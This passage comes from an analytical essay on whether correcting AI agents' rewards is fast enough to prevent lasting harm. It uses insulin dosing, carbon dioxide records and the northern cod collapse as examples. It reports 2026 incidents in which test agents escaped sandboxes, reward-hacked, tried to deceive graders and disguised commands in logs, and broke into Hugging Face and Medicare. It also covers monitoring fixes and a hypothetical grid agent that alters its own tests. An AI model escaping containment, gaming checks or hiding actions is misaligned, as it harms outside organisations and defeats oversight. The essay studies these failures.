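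A manufacturer could plausibly use such a plan to retrain a dosing policy on new patients every few months, with a fixed test before each release. The plan seems harder to apply to Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward, which may shift towards signals that nobody named beforehand. The manufacturer would have to specify which signals the reward could use and how much their weights could change, and show that every resulting policy kept doses within safe limits.

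Testing each update also lengthens the correction lag, during which a faulty policy may stay in use. For insulin the delay is probably justified, because an untested correction can cause an overdose, as the original policy did. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault can tell patients to switch off automatic dosing while it tests a better version, provided they have a safe way to dose by hand.

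### Damage that takes years

High glucose does its damage much more slowly. *Breaking through lag* notes that it can eventually lead to heart disease, kidney disease, and damage to the eyes and nerves. If a complication takes ten years to appear, an agent that learned only from such complications would wait ten years for its first feedback, which is 730 times the length of either five-day hospital trial.

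A reward based on daily glucose readings avoids this wait by using a proxy. The proxy is a good one because earlier medical research has linked better glucose control to fewer complications. This strongly favours grounded rewards, since the agent can respond today to a measurement that predicts damage years ahead. But the agent relies on what doctors learned from earlier patients, and it can't tell from the daily readings alone whether the proxy has stopped working for the person it treats. A policy could keep average glucose on target while slowly causing harm that the sensor does not measure.

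People's complaints might even push the reward in the wrong direction. Low glucose can make someone shaky and frightened within minutes, while moderately high glucose may cause no discomfort. If users rate their satisfaction, their ratings will reflect lows much more than highs, and the system could learn to keep everyone's glucose a little high. Something similar already happens without AI. Ying and colleagues write that fewer than a third of people who take insulin for type 2 diabetes reach their treatment goals, partly because of fear of hypoglycaemia.

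## Carbon dioxide readings and the collapse of the northern cod

Silver and Sutton suggest that a science agent trying to reduce global warming could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. Those levels hardly respond to anything one agent could do in a year, so they would give no early warning of harm. By contrast, high blood glucose takes years to do its damage, but a sensor can detect it within minutes. Fisheries have a similar problem to the climate agent's. In the 1980s, scientists assessing the cod off Newfoundland relied partly on a measurement that still looked good after the stock had begun to shrink. Most of the cod had gone by the time the Canadian government closed the fishery.

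### One billion tonnes in the Mauna Loa record

Scientists measure carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), the number of its molecules in a million molecules of dry air. About 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas make 1 ppm. If an agent removed 1 billion tonnes in a year, which is more than most countries emit, the reading would fall by about 0.13 ppm, out of a total of more than 400. The actual fall would be even smaller, because the ocean and the land start absorbing less carbon dioxide almost as soon as there is less of it in the air.

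The yearly rise in carbon dioxide varies by much more than the agent's effect. According to The Keeling Curve, the website of the long-running record at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, carbon dioxide rose by 2.0 ppm in 2014, 2.1 in 2017, 2.54 in 2019 and 2.0 in 2020. The 2019 and 2020 rises differ by about four times that effect.

If the agent removes the same amount every year, its effect will eventually stand out from this variation. A rough rule for the wait is

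years needed ≈ (2 × typical variation / yearly effect)²

The four figures above have a standard deviation of about 0.26 ppm, so an agent that removes 1 billion tonnes a year has to wait about 16 years. At 2 billion tonnes a year the wait is about four years, and at 4 billion it is about one. The estimate is based on only four years of data. The rule also assumes that everyone else's emissions follow a known path, which makes the agent's task look easier than it is.

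### The fall in emissions in 2020

The pandemic provided a larger test than any agent could arrange. Fossil fuel emissions fell by 7 percent in 2020, or roughly 2.5 billion tonnes, enough to lower the carbon dioxide reading by about 0.3 ppm before the sinks responded. The Keeling Curve describes the fall as too small and too brief to stand out strongly in individual records such as the one from Mauna Loa. The rise in carbon dioxide was 22 percent smaller in 2020 than in 2019, but no smaller than in 2014, when there was no pandemic.

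An agent that had started work in January 2020 with this reward would have seen its score improve sharply compared with the previous year. The improvement would have come from lockdowns and natural variation, not from the agent, but the agent might have learned to repeat whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

Better instruments help to some extent. Weir, Crisp and colleagues (2021), in *Regional impacts of COVID-19 on carbon dioxide detected worldwide from space*, report effects of the pandemic in particular regions, although larger natural variability obscured the signals. Changes in the ocean were even harder to detect. Lovenduski, Swart and colleagues (2021), in *The Ocean Carbon Response to COVID-Related Emissions Reductions*, used a climate model and found that real observations would be nearly incapable of revealing a change in the ocean's acidity. A change in the exchange of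 carbon dioxide between air and sea might be detectable, but only under their most extreme assumption about emissions and with enough observation stations. OCB, a US network of ocean-carbon researchers, warns in its summary of the study that deliberate cuts in emissions may be hard to observe too.

Silver and Sutton could reply that nobody has to use the global figure. An agent that runs carbon capture machines could earn a reward for each tonne a meter records and get feedback the same day. This is a sensible change, but the meter measures a means to the goal. It can't show whether the gas later leaks from storage, or whether a factory elsewhere emits more because the agent's project has made that easier.

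Side effects are harder still, because they may never enter the reward. Suppose the agent recommends planting fast-growing trees across a large area of grassland, and the trees slowly dry out the streams below. Neither the meter nor the Mauna Loa record responds to a dry stream. After ten years the farmers downstream complain, though they may well blame a drought. If someone does trace the problem to the trees, the designers can add stream flow to the reward, and the agent will plan its next forest better. But the existing forest will be ten years old by then, and clearing it would release much of the carbon the agent was rewarded for storing.

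### How the catch rate misled

Northern cod, the Atlantic cod that live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy explain how they and the Canadian government's other scientists came to think there were many more cod than there were.

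The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign fleets took most of it, and had dropped to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast in 1977 and cut the foreign fleets' share. The cod began to recover, and later estimates put their total weight in 1984 at about two and a half times its mid-1970s level.

The scientists tracked the stock mainly through the commercial catch rate, which is the amount of fish that boats caught for a given amount of fishing, and a yearly survey by a research vessel. The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet became more efficient. The survey results were always less encouraging. The assessments usually used a figure about midway between the two, though Baird and colleagues admit that there was no justification for the weight given to each.

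In 1986 the survey found far more cod than the year before. The scientists knew the stock could not have grown so much in a year, but they had reason to distrust the low results of 1984 and 1985, when the water near the bottom was unusually cold and fish might have moved out of the survey's reach. So they let the high number influence their 1987 assessment. Later work showed that the 1986 survey result was far too high and that the stock that year was only about 60 percent of their estimate.

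Cod also gather in dense shoals, and fishing boats look for the shoals. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* sorted the research vessel's tows by how much they caught:

| Catch in one tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |

Areas with a moderate number of fish emptied while the densest shoals remained as common as before, so a skipper who could find them could still fill the nets. After 1992 those shoals disappeared as well.

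Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, thinks people have made too much of the reliance on commercial catch rates. He re-estimated the stock from the research surveys alone. The commercial catch rate had inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how it related to the number of fish was a significant factor in the collapse. His result fits the fact that the scientists found their error more than three years before the fishery closed.

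### From the warning to the moratorium

By the autumn of 1988, the scientists could see that they had overestimated the stock. Under the usual rule, a fuller assessment early in 1989 implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for that year, down from the 266,000 that the 1987 assessment had implied for 1988. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which the assessment suggested would keep the stock about level. Boats caught about 250,000.

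The fisheries minister closed the northern cod fishery on 2 July 1992. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, puts the cod's decline since the early 1960s at as much as 95 percent. Between 30,000 and 40,000 people lost their jobs, about a tenth of the working population.

The correction therefore took eight years from 1984, when the stock began to decline, and about half of that time passed after the scientists had noticed their mistake. An agent that set quotas and was rewarded for the catch would have had little reason to lower them, because the yearly catch stayed between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes from 1982 to 1989. Silver and Sutton list both "yields" and "profit" as possible grounded signals. Complaints would not necessarily have helped either, because a lower quota reduces people's income the same year, while the loss of fish from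 a high quota comes later. The agent might therefore have received most of its complaints when it set quotas low.

### Overfishing, cold water and missing food

When the minister closed the fishery, his department blamed the collapse mainly on "ecological factors", especially cold water. Hutchings, who began working for the department that November, argues that the evidence for this was weak. The surface water off St. John's was unusually cold in 1991 compared with the previous few decades, but the water from 50 metres down was not. Cod had also survived colder and longer spells in the nineteenth century without collapsing. He and his colleagues concluded that overfishing was the main cause. Schijns, Froese and colleagues agree in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021), and blame industrial trawlers, first foreign and then Canadian.

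Scientists also disagree about whether the cod moved south. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* found no such shift. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue that the cod did move in the early 1990s, when the north emptied and 450,000 tonnes appeared in the south at four times the density of the 1980s. If they are right, even an honest and careful observer in the south would have seen the fishing improve just before the collapse.

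In the latest official account, fishing and natural causes both played a large part in the collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Natural mortality then rose from below 0.4 to about 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a natural mortality of M, a share of e^(−M) would survive natural causes for a year, which is 67 of every 100 cod at 0.4 but only eight at 2.5. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, had collapsed in 1991. The department does not fully understand why natural mortality changes so much.

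These explanations are fairly compatible. As Hutchings points out, a small population is more vulnerable to a cold year or a food shortage than a large one, so fishing could have left so few cod that natural conditions easily destroyed the rest. But this is difficult to turn into a reward, because experts still divide the blame differently after more than three decades, with far more data than a single agent would collect from one bad outcome.

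### Thirty-four years of waiting

The minister's 1992 announcement came with a forecast that the cod would recover within two years, with the spawning stock (the total weight of the fish old enough to breed) growing about tenfold by 1994. Hutchings reports that scientists strongly criticised the forecast at a meeting shortly before the announcement, but learned that it was too late to change because the minister already had the graph.

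The northern cod stock fell to its lowest recorded level in 1995. Small inshore fisheries operated in most years of the fishing moratorium, and Schijns and colleagues suspect that opening the fishery too early held back the recovery. The spawning stock grew noticeably from 2010 to 2016 and then stayed about the same until 2024, when the government lifted the moratorium.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock was 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, up from 338,000 two years earlier, with a 70 percent probability of being in the "healthy zone". In June the government raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to the department's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

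The campaign group Oceana Canada disputes the label. Its *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the change of status largely to lower thresholds and a revised estimate, and notes that scientists would have called the same amount of fish critically depleted a few years ago. The department acknowledges in its assessment that falling thresholds have improved the stock's apparent status by more than the growth in fish alone would support. The assessment also left out the results of tagging since 2020, which conflicted with its other data. Still, the department's figures show substantial growth since 2024, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

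The ecosystem has not returned to its earlier state. Capelin are still at roughly 20 percent of their old numbers, according to Oceana Canada. The margin for error is also small. If people remove about 64,000 tonnes of cod a year from all sources, a little more than the new quota, the department estimates a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

### Tipping points in a simulated fishery

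A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state and stays there even after the original pressure eases. Recovery requires reducing the pressure to well below its level just before the change, and sometimes the system doesn't recover at all.

Fish stocks can behave this way if they grow less well when fish are scarce, which biologists call depensation. Schijns and colleagues build it into their model of the cod. If B is the weight of the stock, k the most that the sea can support and r the natural growth rate, the stock normally grows each year by

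r × B × (1 − B/k)

Below a quarter of k, they multiply this growth by 4B/k, a number that shrinks towards zero along with the stock.

A made-up fishery shows what a reinforcement-learning agent would face under these rules. Its k is 1 million tonnes, its r is 0.2, which is within the range considered for cod, and its stock starts at 700,000 tonnes. Each year the agent chooses how much to catch, and its reward is the size of the catch. The stock can replace at most 50,000 tonnes a year, but the agent settles on catching 80,000.

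The agent catches 80 every year for 17 years, and its reward never falls. In the 18th year there are too few fish left to fill the quota. If the agent is rewarded only for results over those 17 years, it does very well, with a total catch of 1,360 against 765 for an agent that takes a sustainable 45 a year. The second agent needs more than 30 years to overtake it.

Now suppose that people stop the fishing completely at some point:

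| Fishing stops after | Stock at that point | Years until the stock is back to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 378 | 3 |
| 14 years | 233 | 7 |
| 17 years | 61 | 25 |

Stopping at 17 years instead of 14 adds 18 years to the recovery, and nothing in the reward distinguishes those three years from the ones before. At 61, the stock also reaches a true tipping point. It grows by less than 3 a year, so a fishery that takes just 3 prevents recovery and slowly wipes it out, although the same sea could have supplied 45 a year indefinitely.

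An agent can learn to avoid this in a simulator, where it can crash the stock thousands of times. If it weighs rewards over a long enough future, it will find that 80 a year is a poor choice. Silver and Sutton expect their agents to plan with such models and to keep updating them from experience. This answers a good part of the objection, since the agent could learn that a fishery can collapse without destroying a real one.

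But the simulator has to contain the threshold. If its designers leave out the factor 4B/k, the stock recovers from 61 in 15 years instead of 25, and a catch of 3 looks harmless. An agent trained there would learn to take risks that the real stock can't withstand. Whether to include the factor is unsettled. According to Schijns and colleagues, the Canadian government's assessment model at the time left it out. The agent's experience would eventually correct the error, but only after the stock had shrunk enough for the two models' predictions to differ. The 1992 forecast shows how wrong a model can be when the stock is that small.

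The northern cod are an uncertain example of a tipping point. Their recovery took decades instead of the two years officials had expected, which is consistent with crossing a threshold. But the cod have at least partly come back, and a long period of poor food could also explain the delay. The distinction mattered little to people who lost their work in 1992. Someone who was 40 when the fishery closed was 72 when it reopened, so the loss was irreversible for them even if a biologist would call the collapse reversible.

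### When a slow world slows the agent

A defender of reward correction could extend Silver and Sutton's "natural brake" from AI's self-improvement to the harm an agent does. Fleets and factories take years to build, and forests take years to grow, so an agent that works through them can do damage only gradually, and people have time to object.

This is right when the action itself is slow. An agent that plants trees can cover only so much land in a season, so neighbours who dislike the first hundred hectares can stop the project before it reaches ten thousand. In the model with a formal guarantee, people get the same protection from slowing a robot down. The cod fishery had this protection too, since the government set a new quota every year and could have cut it sharply in 1989. The people in charge had time to correct their mistake but used it badly, and a better-designed process might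 do better with the same amount of time.

The argument fails when a quick action has slow effects. Someone can release a foreign species into a lake in an afternoon, and fishermen may not notice the consequences for ten years. Signing a quota or approving a dam or a pesticide takes a minute. In these cases, the slowness of the world delays the evidence without slowing the agent. If an agent approves one project a week and the side effects take five years to appear, it will have approved about 260 before the first one causes a complaint.

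Some of those projects will not have started, and people can cancel them. The others will already be affecting rivers, soils and fish stocks, and a better reward will not undo those effects. An agent in this position needs a limit on how many projects it may start before the results of the first ones are in. Such a limit would also delay every good project, which is a real drawback if the agent is trying to slow global warming.

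## AI agents' intrusions into outside systems in 2026

The cod fishery was corrected late because the ocean and the government both responded slowly. An AI laboratory should be able to correct its agents much faster, because it can record almost everything they do and change their training within weeks. The dates of two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 can be used to check this. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days later. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were responsible.

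These were language-model agents in tests or training runs, without some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. They were not lifelong learners of the kind Silver and Sutton describe, but reinforcement learning had shaped their behaviour, and they intruded into the systems of real organisations.

### Warnings from May to July

The behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion began in training, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally set an agent an impossible task, which depended on online files although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get round the restriction through an internal server that supplied software packages. Within days, other agents were using the same server to leave one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed both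 the notes and the forbidden access at about that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must find and exploit security flaws in practice software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by the first minutes of 8 July UTC.

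The staff had repaired the server, but the agents' policy had not changed. During the weeks when the first message board was running, OpenAI had trained the agents that set up the second. A supporter of reward correction could fairly cite this as evidence, since closing one route helps little if an agent has learned to look for others.

### What the agents had learned to do

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another.

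Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

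OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the agents broke into another company for no gain in score. Correcting the reward for the test would therefore not have been enough, because the agents had brought their habits from earlier training.

Similar behaviour had been rewarded in training. OpenAI had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Nobody had a reason to complain about high scores, but when OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that this sort of probing had become more common during a training run.

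### Nine days to find the attacker

Once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrator-level control in several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. The company noticed the intrusion with the help of its AI-based monitoring. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but that the company did not know which model the system used.

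The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents breaking into its internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

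| Step | Date | What happened | Days after the first break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| Detection by the victim | By 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | 5 |
| Detection by OpenAI | 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | 8–9 |
| Stop | 19–25 July | OpenAI halts the tests, then all use and training of the main model involved | 8–14 |
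| Notice | 20–21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public | 9–10 |
| Change in training | 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause | 38 |
| | 26 August | OpenAI describes changes to its rewards | 46 |
| | 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 48 |

The intrusion had ended before OpenAI intervened. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Hugging Face removed the remaining access. OpenAI's intervention a week later protected its own network.

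Even that intervention was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store.

The table also counts the delay from a late starting date. If it counted from the first recorded attempt to escape, on 8 May, the delay before the changes to the rewards would be 110 days. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

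### Eighty-three days at Medicare

The Medicare agent was trying to answer a question about medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents released in November. The dates below are in Australian time; it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got into the portal.

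| Step | Date | What happened | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Stop | None recorded | OpenAI later finds no sign of continuing access | – |
| Detection | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| Notice | 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| | 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
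| | 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| Change in training | By 6 October | OpenAI says it now monitors training in real time | 109 |

OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its records of earlier tests and training. It then waited 29 days before telling Services Australia. During those weeks, the people who could fix the government website's security flaw did not know about it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. This part of the delay therefore created a risk unrelated to the agent's future behaviour.

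OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone, and had learned that it was better to share partial information. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and there were also delays on the government's side, with the news taking nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

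### Passwords can change, but secrets stay known

Most of the technical damage was repairable. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents had proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the company's products. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its package server and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

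A stolen password becomes useless once it is replaced, but other information keeps its value after someone has copied it. The agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code and placed some private data in public datasets. Hugging Face can remove the public copies, but anyone who has already read them will still know what they contained.

The loss to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which appeared to contain security challenges and their solutions. Leaked solutions make a test less useful, but its makers can write new questions. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patients' records or personal information at Medicare. If it had, the patients could not have changed their medical histories the way a company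 changes exposed passwords.

An experiential agent would make this kind of harm harder to repair. OpenAI can delete the files that a test agent copied, but an agent that learns from everything it reads might also store some of the information in its weights. Rolling back the weights to remove that information would erase useful learning too.

### Who was in a position to complain

Correcting an AI agent's rewards requires someone to complain. Hugging Face complained within days but didn't know who was responsible, so its complaint could not affect the agents' training until OpenAI connected it to them. Services Australia did not complain because it had not noticed the breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

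The user's feedback could have made matters worse. Suppose an analyst asks an experiential agent the same question about medical spending and receives an unusually detailed answer. Unless the agent explains where the figures came from, the analyst will probably be pleased, and the agent will learn that breaking into portals leads to satisfied users. Silver and Sutton's signs of concern can come from people other than the user, so an agent could in principle also respond to a third party's distress, but only after the third party learns of the harm.

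Laboratories can also look for harm in their records of what their agents did. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and some of them, like Services Australia, may not have known about it. Unlike waiting for feedback, such a review can reveal harms that nobody would have complained about. OpenAI says that it spends more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $15 million a month, searching about 50 petabytes of data. A smaller company that runs agents for its customers could hardly afford that.

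Anthropic's test incidents involved a gap of similar length. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into an Australian government website.

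### What OpenAI changed

The closest thing to reward correction was a change OpenAI announced in August. It said it was making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the fault directly, because agents that had learned to give up on impossible tasks would have had less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI also began building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to give them.

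The company's August reports contain no before-and-after results for these changes, but they do for other safeguards. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In another test, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have caught most of the dangerous ones in each record it checked.

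OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and finding a known attack in old records is easier than catching a new one as it happens.

Agents may also try to hide what they have done. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent disguised a command it had run. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately see.

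Under a new rule, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have had to stop the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might have mattered even more on 27 June, when staff confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue.

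### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning for models that the company meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A pause prevents a faulty reward from strengthening bad habits while staff work on a better one, though it does not correct the policy a model has already learned. In the meantime, OpenAI moved people to security and alignment and tested its defences.

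On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So the first pause had not made the training environment secure. But OpenAI reacted far more quickly than in June. It stopped the run, and it later said that the wider pause began 11 days before training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on the day of the escape.

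During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the live internet, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Training now runs without internet access.

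OpenAI also became faster at notifying outsiders. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. This is better evidence than the tests on old records because it concerns a new incident, though it also means that another agent had got into a government system.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root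 cause investigations* reports that METR has also called for independent investigations of such incidents to check whether a developer's planned fixes address the causes.

In Australia, the incident led to a government taskforce and a review of official computer systems. In October the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would support a reporting requirement. A mandatory reporting deadline would shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery. By December the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

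OpenAI could pause training because it trains new models separately from the ones its customers use. The makers of an experiential agent could freeze its learning, but it would keep working with the bad behavior it had already learned. They could also switch it off, if the people who depend on it can manage without it for eleven days.

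## An agent that runs a power grid over a long horizon

A utility that let an agent run its grid software could hardly switch the agent off for eleven days. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues use such a grid as an example and prove that a very capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Steven Byrnes argues that even an objective that people keep changing will eventually fail, because a good enough planner will prepare for the changes. Both arguments are theoretical, so they are a different kind of evidence from the records of what happened at Knight or OpenAI.

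### Fewer outages and a hidden risk

In the example, a coding agent develops and maintains the code that manages the grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. Both measures look good, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

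As an invented example, suppose the utility had 40 protective shutdowns a year, each cutting off 5,000 homes for two hours, and the agent reduces them to 10. Customers gain 300,000 home-hours of electricity a year. Suppose the looser thresholds also raise the yearly chance of a three-day blackout in 3 million homes from 0.1 to 2 percent. This adds an expected loss of about 4.1 million home-hours a year, about 14 times the gain. But customers still have a 90 percent chance of getting through the first five years without such a blackout.

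In most versions of this scenario, everyone is pleased for years, so nobody asks for a correction. Until the day of the blackout, an engineer could reverse the mistake in an afternoon by restoring the old thresholds. But engineers have no reason to look, because the agent changed the simulator that should have revealed the danger.

Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a reward against any particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. For example, the utility could penalise changes to thresholds and lock the simulator. The agent might then keep the outage count low in another way, by delaying maintenance that requires switching off a line.

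### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the world or about what the designer wants, like a neural network with random weights. The *contemporary value* is the best average result from such a policy. For the grid, this is the value of the current service under human management, because an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

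An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes, but the agent pursuing it is very capable and knows fully how the world works. The best average result of this pursuit is the *primordial value*. Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random, falls over and lies there with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The second robot rearranges its surroundings into something that may look nothing like the world people know.

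They set a safety threshold between these two values and call any performance below it catastrophic. Under this definition, an agent can cause a catastrophe without killing anyone if the average result is far enough below what people had before.

The definition partly accounts for irreversibility, though it doesn't mention it. In the coding example, an outcome is a whole history of future observations, so a history in which engineers repair a blackout within an hour is much better than one in which a city stays dark for weeks. A low score for the whole history means later repairs did not make up for the damage.

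### Why a safe objective needs so much information

The main theorem gives the least information a proxy reward must contain about the designer's true reward if the agent is to stay above the safety threshold. Call that threshold V, and let q be a number slightly above the primordial value (the exact amount depends on how much results vary). Let p be the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. Then

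bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D = V × log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. With V at 0.5 and q at 0.001, it is about 4 bits. The total is usually enormous because of the factor 1/p. Designers write the reward without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the reward has to identify about a million safe outcomes for one of them to be available, which raises the total from 4 bits to 4 million.

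For the power grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe history of prompts, data and logs could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such histories.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that maximises the proxy. It also assumes that the proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. Finally, it assumes that whether an outcome is good does not depend on whether it is attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is terrible gives no information about the next.

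The last condition clearly doesn't hold for people, and Marklund and colleagues relax it in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward and the rewards of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group. They argue that this chance can be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

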